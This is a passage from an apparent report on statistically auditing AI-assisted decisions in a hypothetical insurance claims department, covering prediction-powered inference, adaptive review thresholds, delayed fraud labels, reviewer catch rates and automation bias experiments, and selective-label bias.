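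average machine label over all cases − average of (machine label − human label) over the audited cases

The first part of the estimator uses the automated labels. The second part uses the cases where a person has supplied the right answer to measure how far those labels are off, and removes that bias. Survey statisticians have long used the same estimator under another name, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge.

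In the invented department, the second model marks 4.0 percent of all decisions as wrong. Among the 1,000 audited decisions, it marks 42 (4.2 percent), while reviewers find 10 errors (1.0 percent). The model therefore overstates the error rate by 3.2 percentage points in the audited sample. Subtracting this overstatement from 4.0 percent gives a combined estimate of 0.8 percent.

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(v₁/n + v₂/N), where v₁ is the variance of the difference between machine and human labels, v₂ is the variance of the machine labels, n is the number of audits and N is the number of cases with only a machine label. Suppose the model flagged 7 of the 10 real errors, but also 35 correct decisions. The margin is then about 1.2 percentage points, twice the 0.6 points the department would get from human audits alone, because the model's false alarms add more noise than its correct labels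 remove.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by giving the machine labels a weight between 0, which ignores them, and 1, which reproduces the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the machine labels are biased. In the example, the best weight is about 0.16, which gives an estimate of 0.97 percent and reduces the margin from 0.62 to 0.58 points. Checking 186,600 decisions by machine therefore narrows the margin about as much as 120 additional human audits would.

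Chen, Guo and Li (2026) show in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* that using machine labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a share roughly equal to R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. An R² of 0.5 therefore roughly halves the number. They tested the rule on three medical datasets. For distinguishing two types of pancreatic cell, a strong model cut the requirement from 785 human labels to 306. For average blood pressure, the best model cut it from 187 to 142. For melanoma, which appeared in 1.8 percent of skin images, the requirement fell only from 1,334 to 1,296, even though the model was fairly good at ranking the images by risk.

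Claims errors resemble the melanoma case. When only 1 percent of decisions are wrong, false alarms outnumber real errors even if the false-alarm rate is low, and R² stays low (about 0.11 in the example). The same model would do better on administrative denials, where a 5 percent error rate with the same detection and false-alarm rates would give an R² of about 0.33 and let the department do a third fewer audits. The department should try the method on strata where errors are common before it pays to label everything.

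The method also has conditions:

- The audited cases must be a random sample of the same decisions that the model labelled. Flagged claims won't do.
- The department must not have trained the checking model on the audited cases, or the model will look more accurate than it is. Splitting the data so that each part serves in turn for training and testing can relax this.
- The human labels must be right, since the method treats them as the truth.
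- There must be enough of them. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that if the correlation is too weak for the number of human labels, the tuned method can do worse than human labels alone. For normally distributed data, the paper's rule of thumb requires a correlation of at least 1/√(n/2 − 2), which is 0.21 for 50 labels and 0.04 for 1,000. With errors as rare as the department's, a day's 50 audits would often contain none, and nobody could choose a sensible weight from them.

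### Letting audit results move the threshold

The random audits described so far measure how well flagging works but don't change which decisions are flagged. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also uses the audit to adjust the flagging. A person reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and a small random share of those above it. The organisation chooses what share of all errors it will allow to escape, such as 10 percent, and the method moves the threshold to keep the actual share close to that target.

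When a random check above the threshold finds an error, the threshold rises so that people review more cases. It rises a lot because people check only one in 200 of those decisions, so one error found suggests about 200 others. When reviewers find an error below the threshold, where they would have seen it anyway, the threshold falls slightly, and over time the rises and falls balance.

The guarantee doesn't require accurate confidence scores or a stable error rate. Poor scores increase the number of reviews rather than the number of escaped errors. Gibbs and colleagues tested their methods on unsafe answers from AI models, notes on interview transcripts, and the labelling of texts and images. The share of escaped errors was generally close to the target, though some methods slightly exceeded it on a set of answers designed to fool automated judges.

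The invented department could not adopt this method unchanged. The method assumes that all reviews cost the same and that reviewers are always right, and it sets no upper limit on the number of reviews. If the current flags select only 27 percent of errors, letting no more than 10 percent escape would take far more than 220 reviews a day.

Updating the threshold in batches is also a problem, because the possible gap between target and result grows with the size of the batch. If the department updated once a day, after 9,500 decisions, the formula would take centuries to guarantee a result within 5 percentage points of the target. The actual result could be much better than this worst case, but a department that wants to rely on the guarantee needs to update in small batches.

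### When audits justify automation

A bank that approves a fraudulent payment may not find out until the customer disputes it weeks later, so audit evidence can be old by the time anyone uses it. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks which payments software should be allowed to decide alone given this delay. The software gives each payment a fraud score. It could approve payments with low scores and block those with high ones, while analysts decide the rest. The organisation limits the error rate for each automatic action and permits automation only where the audits support it.

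The procedure has seven steps in each period:

1. Choose payments for audit at random, each with the same known probability.
2. Use only those audits whose true outcome has arrived.
3. For each possible score threshold, count the audits and errors in a time window fixed beforehand, and calculate the average age of that evidence.
4. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the error rate and add an allowance for change since the audits. The threshold qualifies only if the total is within the organisation's limit.
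5. Pick the qualifying thresholds that automate the most payments. If none qualifies for approval or for blocking, switch that automatic action off.
6. If the approve and block ranges overlap, keep automatic approval and switch off automatic blocking.
7. Send everything else to analysts, and count audits of automated payments as part of the same workload.

The allowance in step 4 is the largest rise in the error rate per period that the organisation is prepared to assume, multiplied by the average age of the evidence. Deng proves that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Two worlds could have identical scores, past audits and known outcomes, even though every payment the software is about to approve is honest in one and fraudulent in the other. Because the organisation has the same evidence in both, any procedure will make the same decision in both and be wrong every time in one of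 them. More past audits don't help, because the two worlds differ only in outcomes that nobody has seen yet.

The allowance can be added to the earlier calculation for clean samples. The invented department gets its audit results the same day, but when it pools 20 days of audits, those results are on average 9.5 working days old. If it assumes the error rate could rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, it has to allow for a rise of almost half a point. To support a claim of "below 1 percent", it would then need 570 audits without an error instead of 299. If the allowance reached a full point, no number of audits would be enough.

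Testing many thresholds also raises the number of clean audits required, because with enough attempts one threshold will pass by luck. With 40 possible thresholds for each of two actions and an overall error probability of 5 percent, Deng's formula would require 784 clean audits in the first period, even with no allowance for change.

#### Results on three datasets

Deng tried the procedure on public records of online payments, card payments and bitcoin transactions. In each test, Deng fitted the scoring model on earlier records and applied the procedure to later ones. The datasets already contained the true outcomes, so Deng simulated the audits by revealing a random share of them after a delay of three periods (a period was a day for the online payments and an hour for the card payments). The table gives the main results, with the allowance for change set to zero.

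| Dataset | Audit rate | Error limit for approvals | Automated | Reviewed by people | Fraud among automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 10% | 2% | 84.4% | 24.1% | 1.4% |
| ULB-Worldline, card payments | 20% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 46.0% | 0.01% |
| Elliptic++, bitcoin transactions | 30% | 2% | 81.3% | 43.1% | 1.9% |

The automated and reviewed shares add up to more than 100 percent because people also audit some of the automated payments. In one period of the online payments, the software approved 2,777 of 3,267 payments and analysts decided the other 490. Another 308 audits of approved payments brought the human workload to 798. At that point, the procedure had 6,643 completed audits with 85 errors, and the upper confidence limit was 1.906 percent, just under the 2 percent limit.

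Audits therefore support automation but also use up the time it was meant to save. In a wider test on the online payments, auditing 5 percent of them provided too little evidence to automate more, so people still reviewed 27.0 percent of all payments. Auditing 10 percent reduced that share to 23.2 percent. Auditing 20 and 30 percent raised it again, to 29.5 and 37.6 percent, because the additional audits no longer allowed much more automation. The best audit rate depended on the dataset and the delay.

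Slow answers made it even less likely that there was enough evidence for some automation. For the card payments at a 10 percent audit rate, there was enough 25.4 percent of the time with no delay and 2.9 percent of the time with a seven-hour delay.

#### How far to trust the results

The headline results depend heavily on the assumption that the error rate doesn't change. If the organisation assumed that the error rate could rise by 2.5 percent of its limit each period, automation fell to 5.4 percent for both online and card payments and to 59.5 percent for bitcoin transactions. If it assumed a possible rise of 10 percent of the limit each period, automation fell to zero for all three.

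Assuming too little change is the more dangerous mistake. In simulations where conditions had worsened and the error rate was above the limit, the procedure wrongly permitted automation in up to 4 percent of cases with the correct allowance for change, 61 percent with half that allowance and nearly 100 percent with none. When the allowance was too high, the procedure almost never permitted automation that was safe. Deng tried to estimate a suitable allowance from past audits but found them too sparse, so an organisation has to choose it largely by judgment.

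Other results are less reassuring than the averages. The share of card payments automated ranged from about 33 to 96 percent, depending on which payments were randomly drawn for audit. People reviewed 46 percent of card payments on average, but they had to review all of them in the busiest 5 percent of periods, which would have overwhelmed a team staffed for the average. For bitcoin transactions, the actual error rate exceeded the limit in about a fifth of the periods in which the software made automatic decisions. Fraud tended to be in larger card payments, so the share of money lost was about three times the share of payments.

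Simpler policies sometimes required less review. With thresholds fixed once from early audits, people reviewed 29.1 percent of card payments instead of 46.0 percent, and the fraud rate among approvals stayed well below the limit. With a similar sequential method that made no allowance for change, they reviewed 38.9 percent. Deng attributes this second difference to the allowance for old evidence, but that allowance was zero in this comparison, so the difference more likely comes from how the two methods select evidence and calculate their limits.

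No analysts took part in these tests, and Deng used the three datasets while developing the method. Before a further test on synthetic bank account applications, Deng predicted that the largest allowance would switch off all automation, but 99.2 percent of the decisions remained automated.

The audit rates would not work for the invented department. Auditing 10 percent of its 9,330 unflagged decisions would take 933 reviews a day, more than its entire capacity of 720. But the number of audits is what matters, and at 50 a day the department would collect the 6,643 from the online payments example in about 133 working days. By then the average audit would be more than three months old. The department could shorten the wait by accepting a looser limit or testing fewer thresholds. For now, its audits can support broad statements about large groups of claims, but not much finer ones.

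### When to sample more

Fifty audits a day keep a long-run estimate up to date but are slow to reveal a change. Suppose the error rate doubles from 1 to 2 percent. If the department compares 1,000 audits from before the change with 1,000 from after it, a standard statistical test will detect the difference slightly less than half the time. The second 1,000 audits take 20 working days, during which 186,600 unflagged decisions take effect with the higher error rate. The department should increase sampling when it has another reason to expect a change.

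There is no established schedule for this. Rao and colleagues list detecting drift, a gradual change in a system's inputs or behaviour, among the challenges for experts, and how often to monitor among the open questions. But four kinds of event are good reasons to sample more.

When the department replaces its software or the supplier updates it, past audits describe a system that no longer makes the decisions, so the count starts again at zero. At 50 audits a day, the department needs six days to collect 299, and about 56,000 unflagged decisions take effect in the meantime. If it moves 100 of its 170 daily flagged reviews to the random audit, it needs only two days. It could also use the new model on only a tenth of its claims at first. It would need about the same number of audits, but a tenth as many people would be exposed to any new mistakes.

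The software may start to receive new kinds of data, such as claims from a newly acquired plan, bills for a new treatment or summaries from a different tool. If the new group has 60 claims a day, the ordinary audit will draw one about every three days. The department should make the group a temporary stratum and audit perhaps 20 of its claims a day until it has a usable estimate.

Five clinics complaining about the same kind of denial may have found a systematic error or may be better organised than others. Reading the five files will show whether those denials were wrong. To find out how common the error is, auditors need a random sample of similar denials that nobody complained about. The same applies when appeals of one type of denial suddenly start to succeed.

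The department can watch for drift in figures that take no extra work to collect, such as the share of claims the software pays in full, its average confidence or the mix of billing codes. A sudden shift is a reason to audit more. Steady figures don't prove that the decisions are correct, because these figures, like the flags, can miss errors that follow a change in coverage policy.

The department should decide in advance how large each additional sample will be. If auditors stop as soon as the results look good, they will sometimes stop on a lucky run, and the calculated confidence level will no longer hold. The department should also record the additional audits as separate strata with their own sampling probabilities. Otherwise a month with many complaints about denials will look like a month in which the software got worse.

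## Checking that reviewers catch errors

The sample sizes for the random audit were based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they examine, but in practice they miss some. Of the wrong decisions that reviewers examine, the share they correct is called the catch rate. It can be low even when coverage is complete, so an organisation has to measure it separately.

### Why reviewers miss errors

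The most obvious reason reviewers miss errors is that they have too little time. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys check requests for default judgment, in which a creditor asks to win a debt case because the debtor never responded. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attorneys have about four minutes to check more than a dozen legal requirements. Law students the researchers trained to do the same check took 14.1 minutes per case. Judging by the students' findings, the court should have refused 4 percent of the 188 judgments it had granted and reduced the amount in 10 percent.

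A reviewer who reads only the software's summary will also miss any error caused by what the summary leaves out, such as an earlier knee operation. A summary without links to the original record is hard to verify, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more often to AI outputs that are harder to verify.

Errors are also rare, which makes it difficult to keep looking for them. In the invented department, 20 reviewers share 50 random audits a day. If 0.95 percent of those decisions are wrong, each reviewer will see a wrong one about once every 42 working days. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on software security, cites research in which both experts and novices became complacent when an automated system was usually right.

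Managers can make all of this worse. If reviewers can approve 50 denials with one click, some will. Cigna's doctors allegedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Under a target of 36 reviews a day, a reviewer who spends half an hour finding a mistake is penalised for it. Reviewers can often agree with the software in one click but must write an explanation if they disagree. Mello and colleagues also report concerns that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs.

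Training reviewers to resist automation bias does little about such pressures. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the organisation using a system controls many causes of this bias, including motivation and working conditions. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires the company that supplies the system to make human overseers aware of the bias.

### Experiments with wrong AI advice

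*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

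Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those whose recommendations contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably larger. Because the comparison group had correct AI advice, the trial doesn't show that physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with no AI.

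Experience partly protects reviewers against accepting wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an earlier study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. They first saw ten correct suggestions, to build trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

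Reviewers also catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had prepared them by hand. Participants caught 82 percent of figures with mistyped digits and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure. All participants checked the same ten tables, so each percentage rests on only a few examples. Still, the result is a warning for insurers, because applying a coverage rule wrongly is closer to the last kind of error than to a typing mistake.

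Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the other half but rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only £0.75. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

AI advice can also improve human review, as Worledge and colleagues found in their main experiment. They randomly divided 66 law students into two groups and gave each student 12 debt cases to check, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. One group worked without AI, and the other saw AI recommendations with quotations from the court file and links to the source pages. The software had checked that each quotation appeared in the file.

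The table shows the percentage of correct judgments on each legal requirement.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 78 | 87 | 88 |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86 | 94 | 95 |
| Debtor's address | 85 | 89 | 92 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88 | 92 | 93 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95 | 96 | 98 |
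| Sworn declaration | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90 | 93 | 91 |

On average, students with AI were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than students without it. They caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though this difference was not statistically significant. However, they followed some wrong recommendations on points that students without AI had judged correctly.

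Most of the cases met most of the requirements, so high accuracy partly reflects correct decisions to accept them. There is much less evidence on how well the students caught serious errors. Unaided students rejected 8 of 11 cases with defects that should have prevented judgment, and students with AI rejected 9 of 11.

These experiments' results may differ partly because of who took part and how easily they could check the advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work. But the Pakistani physicians were also doing a familiar kind of task, so an insurer can't assume that its clinicians are immune and has to test them on its own claims.

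### Conditions for effective review

Ghanem proposes conditions that a human review must meet and an indicator for each. The paper draws them from earlier research and reports no new experiment. The table adapts five of the conditions to a claims department.

| Condition | What reviewers need | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The ability to decide the claim without the software | Catch rate on known errors with no recommendation shown |
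| Time | As long as a careful reading of the file takes | Median review time compared with timed careful reviews; length of the queue |
| Information | The original record, the current coverage rule and the software's uncertainty | Share of files with any of these missing; share of reviews in which someone opened the record |
| Judgement before the machine's answer | A chance to record their own view first | Share of reviews with a recorded first view; how often that view differs from the software's |
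| Vigilance | Errors often enough to keep them looking | Catch rate over time; override rate compared with the software's measured error rate |

Ghanem also asks for reviewers independent of the team that builds or runs the software, and for a tested way to stop it.

Some indicators, such as review time, can reveal a bad review but can't confirm a good one. A median of 40 seconds rules out careful reading of a long medical record, but a median of 12 minutes is weak evidence of one, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. Even honest effort doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch errors. Beck and colleagues found that participants spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on correct ones, averaging 54 and 55 seconds.

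### What the override rate can show

The override rate is the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. It is easy to calculate, but managers need to compare it with the software's error rate on the same kind of case.

Suppose specialists reread a random sample of the invented department's 500 daily medical denials and conclude that 5 percent are wrong, or 25 a day. If the department's clinicians reverse only one denial a day, they catch at most 1 error in 25, and something is wrong with the review, whatever the written procedure requires. If the software's error rate were 0.1 percent, clinicians who caught every error would reverse only about one denial every two days.

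The specialists who measure the error rate need to be different people from the clinicians under test. If the same people do both jobs in the same way, they will miss the same errors both times, and the low override rate will appear to match a low error rate.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. If the clinicians reverse 50 denials a day, they may be correcting all 25 errors and reversing 25 correct denials, or correcting only 5 errors and reversing 45 correct denials. Setting a target would make the rate even less useful. Clinicians who had to reverse 5 percent of denials could pick 25 at random, and on average only one or two of those would be wrong. To interpret the rate, the department needs someone else to check a sample of the reversals and a sample of the agreements.

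### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

A seeded case is a case with a known right answer, added to the queue to measure the catch rate. The invented department prepares 100 claims that its software decided wrongly, removes any sign of the later correction and adds five a day to the queue for 20 working days. Reviewers know about the test but can't tell which claims are seeded. The claims system intercepts each seeded decision before it can trigger a payment or a letter.

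Reviewers correct 70 of the 100 seeded cases, so the estimated catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 79 percent. That is precise enough to judge the team, but the test shows very little about individual reviewers. Each of the 20 reviewers sees about five seeded cases, and a reviewer who catches three could have a true catch rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent.

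The test uses five of the 720 daily reviews. Planting many more errors could distort the result, because reviewers who see one every hour will look harder than usual. Some extra vigilance is welcome, but the measured catch rate will then remain valid only if the department keeps planting errors at the same rate.

#### Correcting the audit

The seeded test also implies that the random audit will understate the error rate if the same reviewers carry it out. About 89 of the 9,330 unflagged decisions are wrong each day, a true error rate of 0.95 percent. If the reviewers catch 70 percent of errors, the audit's measured rate will average 0.95 × 0.70, or about 0.66 percent. The department's estimate will then be too low by about 27 wrong decisions a day, even if the sample is perfectly random. A larger sample will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this bias.

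When false alarms are negligible, the correction is simple:

true error rate = error rate found in the audit / catch rate

Dividing 0.66 percent by 0.70 gives back about 0.95 percent. Using the catch rates at the two ends of the confidence interval would give 0.84 or 1.1 percent. The audit adds more uncertainty than the catch rate does, because reviewers would find about 7 errors on average in 1,000 audits but could easily find 3 or 11 by chance.

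False alarms are negligible only if they are rare compared with real errors. Suppose auditors also mark 0.5 percent of correct decisions as wrong. The audit would then report about 1.16 percent, and dividing by 0.70 would give 1.66 percent, far above the true rate. The full formula is:

true error rate = (rate found − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The department can measure its false-alarm rate by seeding correct decisions too. It can also have a second person check every error that auditors report, which lets it go back to the simple formula. This adds very little work, since auditors report only about 12 errors per 1,000 audits.

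#### Choosing realistic errors

The correction works only if reviewers catch seeded errors about as often as real ones. Suppose they catch 82 percent of typing errors and 31 percent of misapplied rules, as in the study by Beck and colleagues. If 80 of the 100 seeded cases contain typing errors and the other 20 contain misapplied rules, the measured catch rate will be about 72 percent. If 60 percent of the real errors are misapplied rules and the rest are typing errors, the true catch rate is about 51 percent. With a true error rate of 0.95 percent, reviewers would find an error rate of about 0.49 percent, and dividing that by the measured catch rate would give an estimate of 0.68 percent.

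The software's own past errors are better for testing reviewers than mistakes that staff invent. Ghanem suggests dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the software's errors by their miss rate on errors from elsewhere. If they miss 45 percent of the software's errors and 30 percent of the others, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that reviewers tend to overlook the same things as the software, perhaps because they read its summary first.

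Past errors also have a weakness, because the department knows only about those that someone noticed. Errors found through appeals may be easier to recognise than those nobody contested. Errors from the random audit are more representative, particularly if two people independently examined each file. The 70 percent may still be too high, which would make the corrected error rate too low.

### Remedies and their cost in reviews

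The department can try several ways to raise its catch rate, nearly all of which take reviewers' time. The assumptions in this table are invented.

| Remedy | Assumption | Reviews lost a day, out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the recommendation at first | Adds 2 minutes to every review | 120 |
| Double review of random audits | A second person reads all 50 | 50 |
| Double review of medical denials | A second person reads all 500 | 500 |
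| Load limit | At most 30 reviews per person | 120 |
| Rotation between types of claim | 12 minutes per review in the first week of each four-week posting | 30 |

**Hiding the recommendation** makes reviewers form their own view before they see the software's answer. Ghanem cites an experiment in which this kind of design reduced over-reliance, but treats greater independence between reviewers' errors and the software's as a hypothesis to test. In a claims department, clinicians may still guess the recommendation if they receive only requests that the software declined to approve. To prevent this, the department would have to mix in some requests that the software approved, say 50 a day, and clinicians would have to review those too.

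**Double review** catches more errors than a single review, but the gain is limited because people tend to miss the same difficult errors. If two people each catch 70 percent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.3², or 91 percent. Suppose instead that each catches all of the obvious half of errors and 40 percent of the subtle half, which still averages 70 percent. Together they would then catch 82 percent. The gain also depends on the second reviewer not seeing the first one's answer. The department doesn't have the capacity to review every medical denial twice, since that alone would take 1,000 reviews a day, but it could do so for the few that involve the most dangerous delays.

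**A load limit** protects the time reviewers have for each case. It also makes the shortage visible, because cases above the limit have to wait or go unreviewed. A limit of 30 gives each reviewer 12 minutes per case, which is enough for the hidden-recommendation step. The department could therefore introduce both measures and lose 120 reviews instead of 240. After the 500 mandatory reviews, it would have 100 left for all other cases.

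Ghanem predicts that at high volumes, people who audit a sample carefully will catch more errors than people who must approve every action. This is another untested hypothesis. Where the law requires a clinician to review each denial, an insurer can't audit only a sample, but it can have the software propose fewer denials.

**Rotation** between types of claim is easy to arrange and is meant to keep reviewers reading closely, since they may stop doing so after months of similar claims. It can do harm if it moves reviewers away from what they know, so a cardiologist should not rotate into reviewing spinal surgery claims. The department should compare the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch before and after a rotation to see whether fresh attention makes up for lost familiarity.

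A warning on the screen takes almost no reviewer time. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with optional ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light signal based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

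The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on models that may make the same mistakes as the first, and a green light on a wrong denial could make a clinician less careful than they would be with no light. Before relying on the traffic light, an insurer should seed some cases with a misleading green light.

If the department has time for only a little checking, it should start with the random audit. Each of the 50 audited decisions represents about 187 others, so a missed error there distorts the whole estimate. To read every audited file twice, with the recommendation hidden at first both times, the department would have to cut its reviews of flagged claims from 170 to 100 a day.

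### Whether clinicians should work without an AI-written summary

Mello and colleagues at Stanford call human review at insurers "toothless". Critics fear that the reviews required by law are too superficial to prevent wrongful denials. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess more complex requests without first being given an AI tool's summary and recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time.

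The proposal would remove two causes of missed errors. Clinicians would read the original file, where they could notice the earlier knee operation that a summary left out, and they would not see a recommendation they might defer to. Mello and colleagues add that insurance staff who work under extreme time pressure and know little about AI may struggle to spot its errors. Some tools also learn from the outputs users accept, so uncorrected mistakes could make later recommendations worse.

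The most immediate objection is that reviewers may not have enough time. If reading a complex file without a summary takes 15 minutes instead of 10, the invented department can complete only 480 reviews a day, fewer than its 500 mandatory ones. If clinicians skimmed to keep up, patients could get worse reviews than before. An insurer could hire more clinicians, and the expense may be justified for refused treatment, but a rule that ignores staffing would not guarantee that clinicians read files carefully.

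A different objection comes from the court experiment, in which students who used AI were both faster and more accurate. People miss facts in long files, and some of the facts software finds will support the patient's case. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* similarly reports that cardiologists overseeing an AI system usually caught its invented findings, and that together they made fewer errors overall.

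These results don't settle what insurers should do. The law students checked mostly factual requirements, such as whether a date appeared in a document, while deciding medical necessity often requires judgment. Worledge and colleagues also designed their tool for checking, with verified quotations. Verifying a quotation confirms that the sentence is in the file, but not that the software found every relevant sentence.

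The proposal would also be hard to enforce. The insurer would decide which requests count as complex, and a regulator would need access logs to confirm what clinicians had on their screens. Even without the insurer's summary, the clinician might not get an unfiltered record, because the doctor's office may have used AI to write the request.

A narrower rule might keep most of the benefit. Software could highlight relevant passages in the record, including those that favour approval, but show no conclusion until the clinician had recorded one. Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students that offers some support. AI highlighting cut the students' time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

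An insurer could test this on its own files by randomly assigning seeded wrong denials either to clinicians who see an AI summary with a recommendation or to clinicians who see only highlighted passages. Some of the summaries should leave out the deciding fact. The insurer would need about 290 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 70 to 80 percent. Those 580 reviews are less than a day's work for the hypothetical department, but it would have to spread them over several weeks to keep the seeded cases rare.

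## Estimating the errors that escape review

An organisation can use random audits and seeded cases to estimate how many wrong decisions take effect despite its review. It first has to know which kinds of error to look for, because a review aimed at large or suspicious claims can miss some kinds entirely. The table lists seven kinds of error, each with an invented example from claims handling.

| Kind of error | Example | Why it escapes |
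|---|---|---|
| Confident error | The software pays for knee surgery with 99 percent confidence, but the summary omits that the patient was hurt at work and another insurer should pay | The claim looks ordinary, so no flag selects it |
| Small amount | The software overpays 20 blood tests a day by $12 each | Each claim is far below any review threshold |
| Administrative denial or reduced payment | The software changes the code for a long consultation to a short one and pays the clinic $60 less | No law requires a clinician to look, and an appeal may cost the clinic more than $60 |
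| Uncontested wrong approval | The software approves a second scan that the patient doesn't need | Patient and clinic both got what they asked for |
| Harmful delay | A request for a cancer drug waits nine days, then a clinician approves it | The final decision is right |
| Systematic error | The plan now covers 20 physiotherapy sessions, but the software still refuses the thirteenth | Each refusal looks like thousands of earlier, correct ones |
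| Error a reviewer missed | A clinician confirms a denial without noticing an earlier operation in the record | The department counts the case as reviewed |

One mistake can belong in several rows. The outdated physiotherapy limit, for example, is a systematic error that produces administrative denials, many of them for small amounts. Small amounts also add up, as with the blood tests, which cost the insurer $60,000 over 250 working days.

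An auditor who checks only whether the final answer was right will miss the harmful delay. To count delays, the auditor has to compare the dates of the request and the decision and judge whether the wait mattered. Auditors can also easily confirm a systematic error by mistake. If the auditor's screen shows the same outdated limit that the software used, refusing the thirteenth session will seem correct, so auditors need the current policy. Someone should also group the errors they find by cause, because three requests wrongly refused under one rule in a month suggest a fault in the software.

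### Selective labels

In the invented department, 34 of the 170 flagged claims are wrong, or 20 percent. Applying that rate to the 9,330 unflagged decisions would give an estimate of 1,866 errors a day, but there are actually about 88. This is the selective labels problem from the earlier discussion of flags.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a graduate student advising a microlending company. Loan officers decided on applications, and the company had repayment records only for the loans they approved. It could therefore check whether the borrower had defaulted when a proposed AI system would have refused an approved loan, but it had no such record when the system would have made a loan that an officer had refused.

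An insurer can usually reopen a paid or denied claim and work out the right answer from the file, whereas a lender would have to make a loan it had refused to find out whether the refusal was right. Refused treatment is an intermediate case, because the file may show whether the request met the insurer's criteria but not how the patient would have done with the treatment.

Auditing more cases chosen in the same way makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) shows this with constructed examples in which scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and auditors check every case above 0.5 but very few below it. If each outcome equals its score, the true average is 0.5, but the average among audited cases is close to 0.75. In another example, low-scoring cases all have an outcome of 1 and high-scoring ones have an outcome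 of 1 minus the score. The true average is then 0.625, but the audited average is close to 0.25. The audited average can therefore be too high or too low. Weighting the audited cases as in the stratified audit corrects the average if every case had some chance of selection.

### Training a model on past reviews

As the earlier example of unopened physiotherapy claims showed, an error model can inherit the gaps in past flags, and the distortion can be large even if reviewers open a few of those claims. Suppose the department has 1,000 surgical claims and 1,000 physiotherapy claims, with 50 wrong decisions in each group. Reviewers open half of the surgical claims and 2 percent of the physiotherapy claims, and recognise every error they see. On average, they find 25 errors in surgery and 1 in physiotherapy. If the department records every unopened claim as correct, a new model trained on those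 records will estimate that surgical claims are 25 times as likely to be wrong, and will again flag surgical claims for review.

Medical researchers often make the same assumption when they treat patients without a test result as healthy. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, warn that a model trained this way can amplify the bias in who gets tested. For example, doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so the model may recommend fewer tests for women. Chang and Wiens's method estimates the likely results for untested patients and adjusts for how often doctors test similar people, but it can't learn about a group that doctors never test.

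Leaving unopened claims out of the training data avoids false "correct" labels, but the model must then extrapolate to claims unlike any in that data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, studied this problem with 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County. The county knew whether a child was later placed outside the home only if call workers had chosen to investigate. In a partly artificial version of the data, a model trained on investigated calls performed badly on calls that workers had confidently and correctly dismissed, and tests on investigated calls alone did not reveal this weakness.

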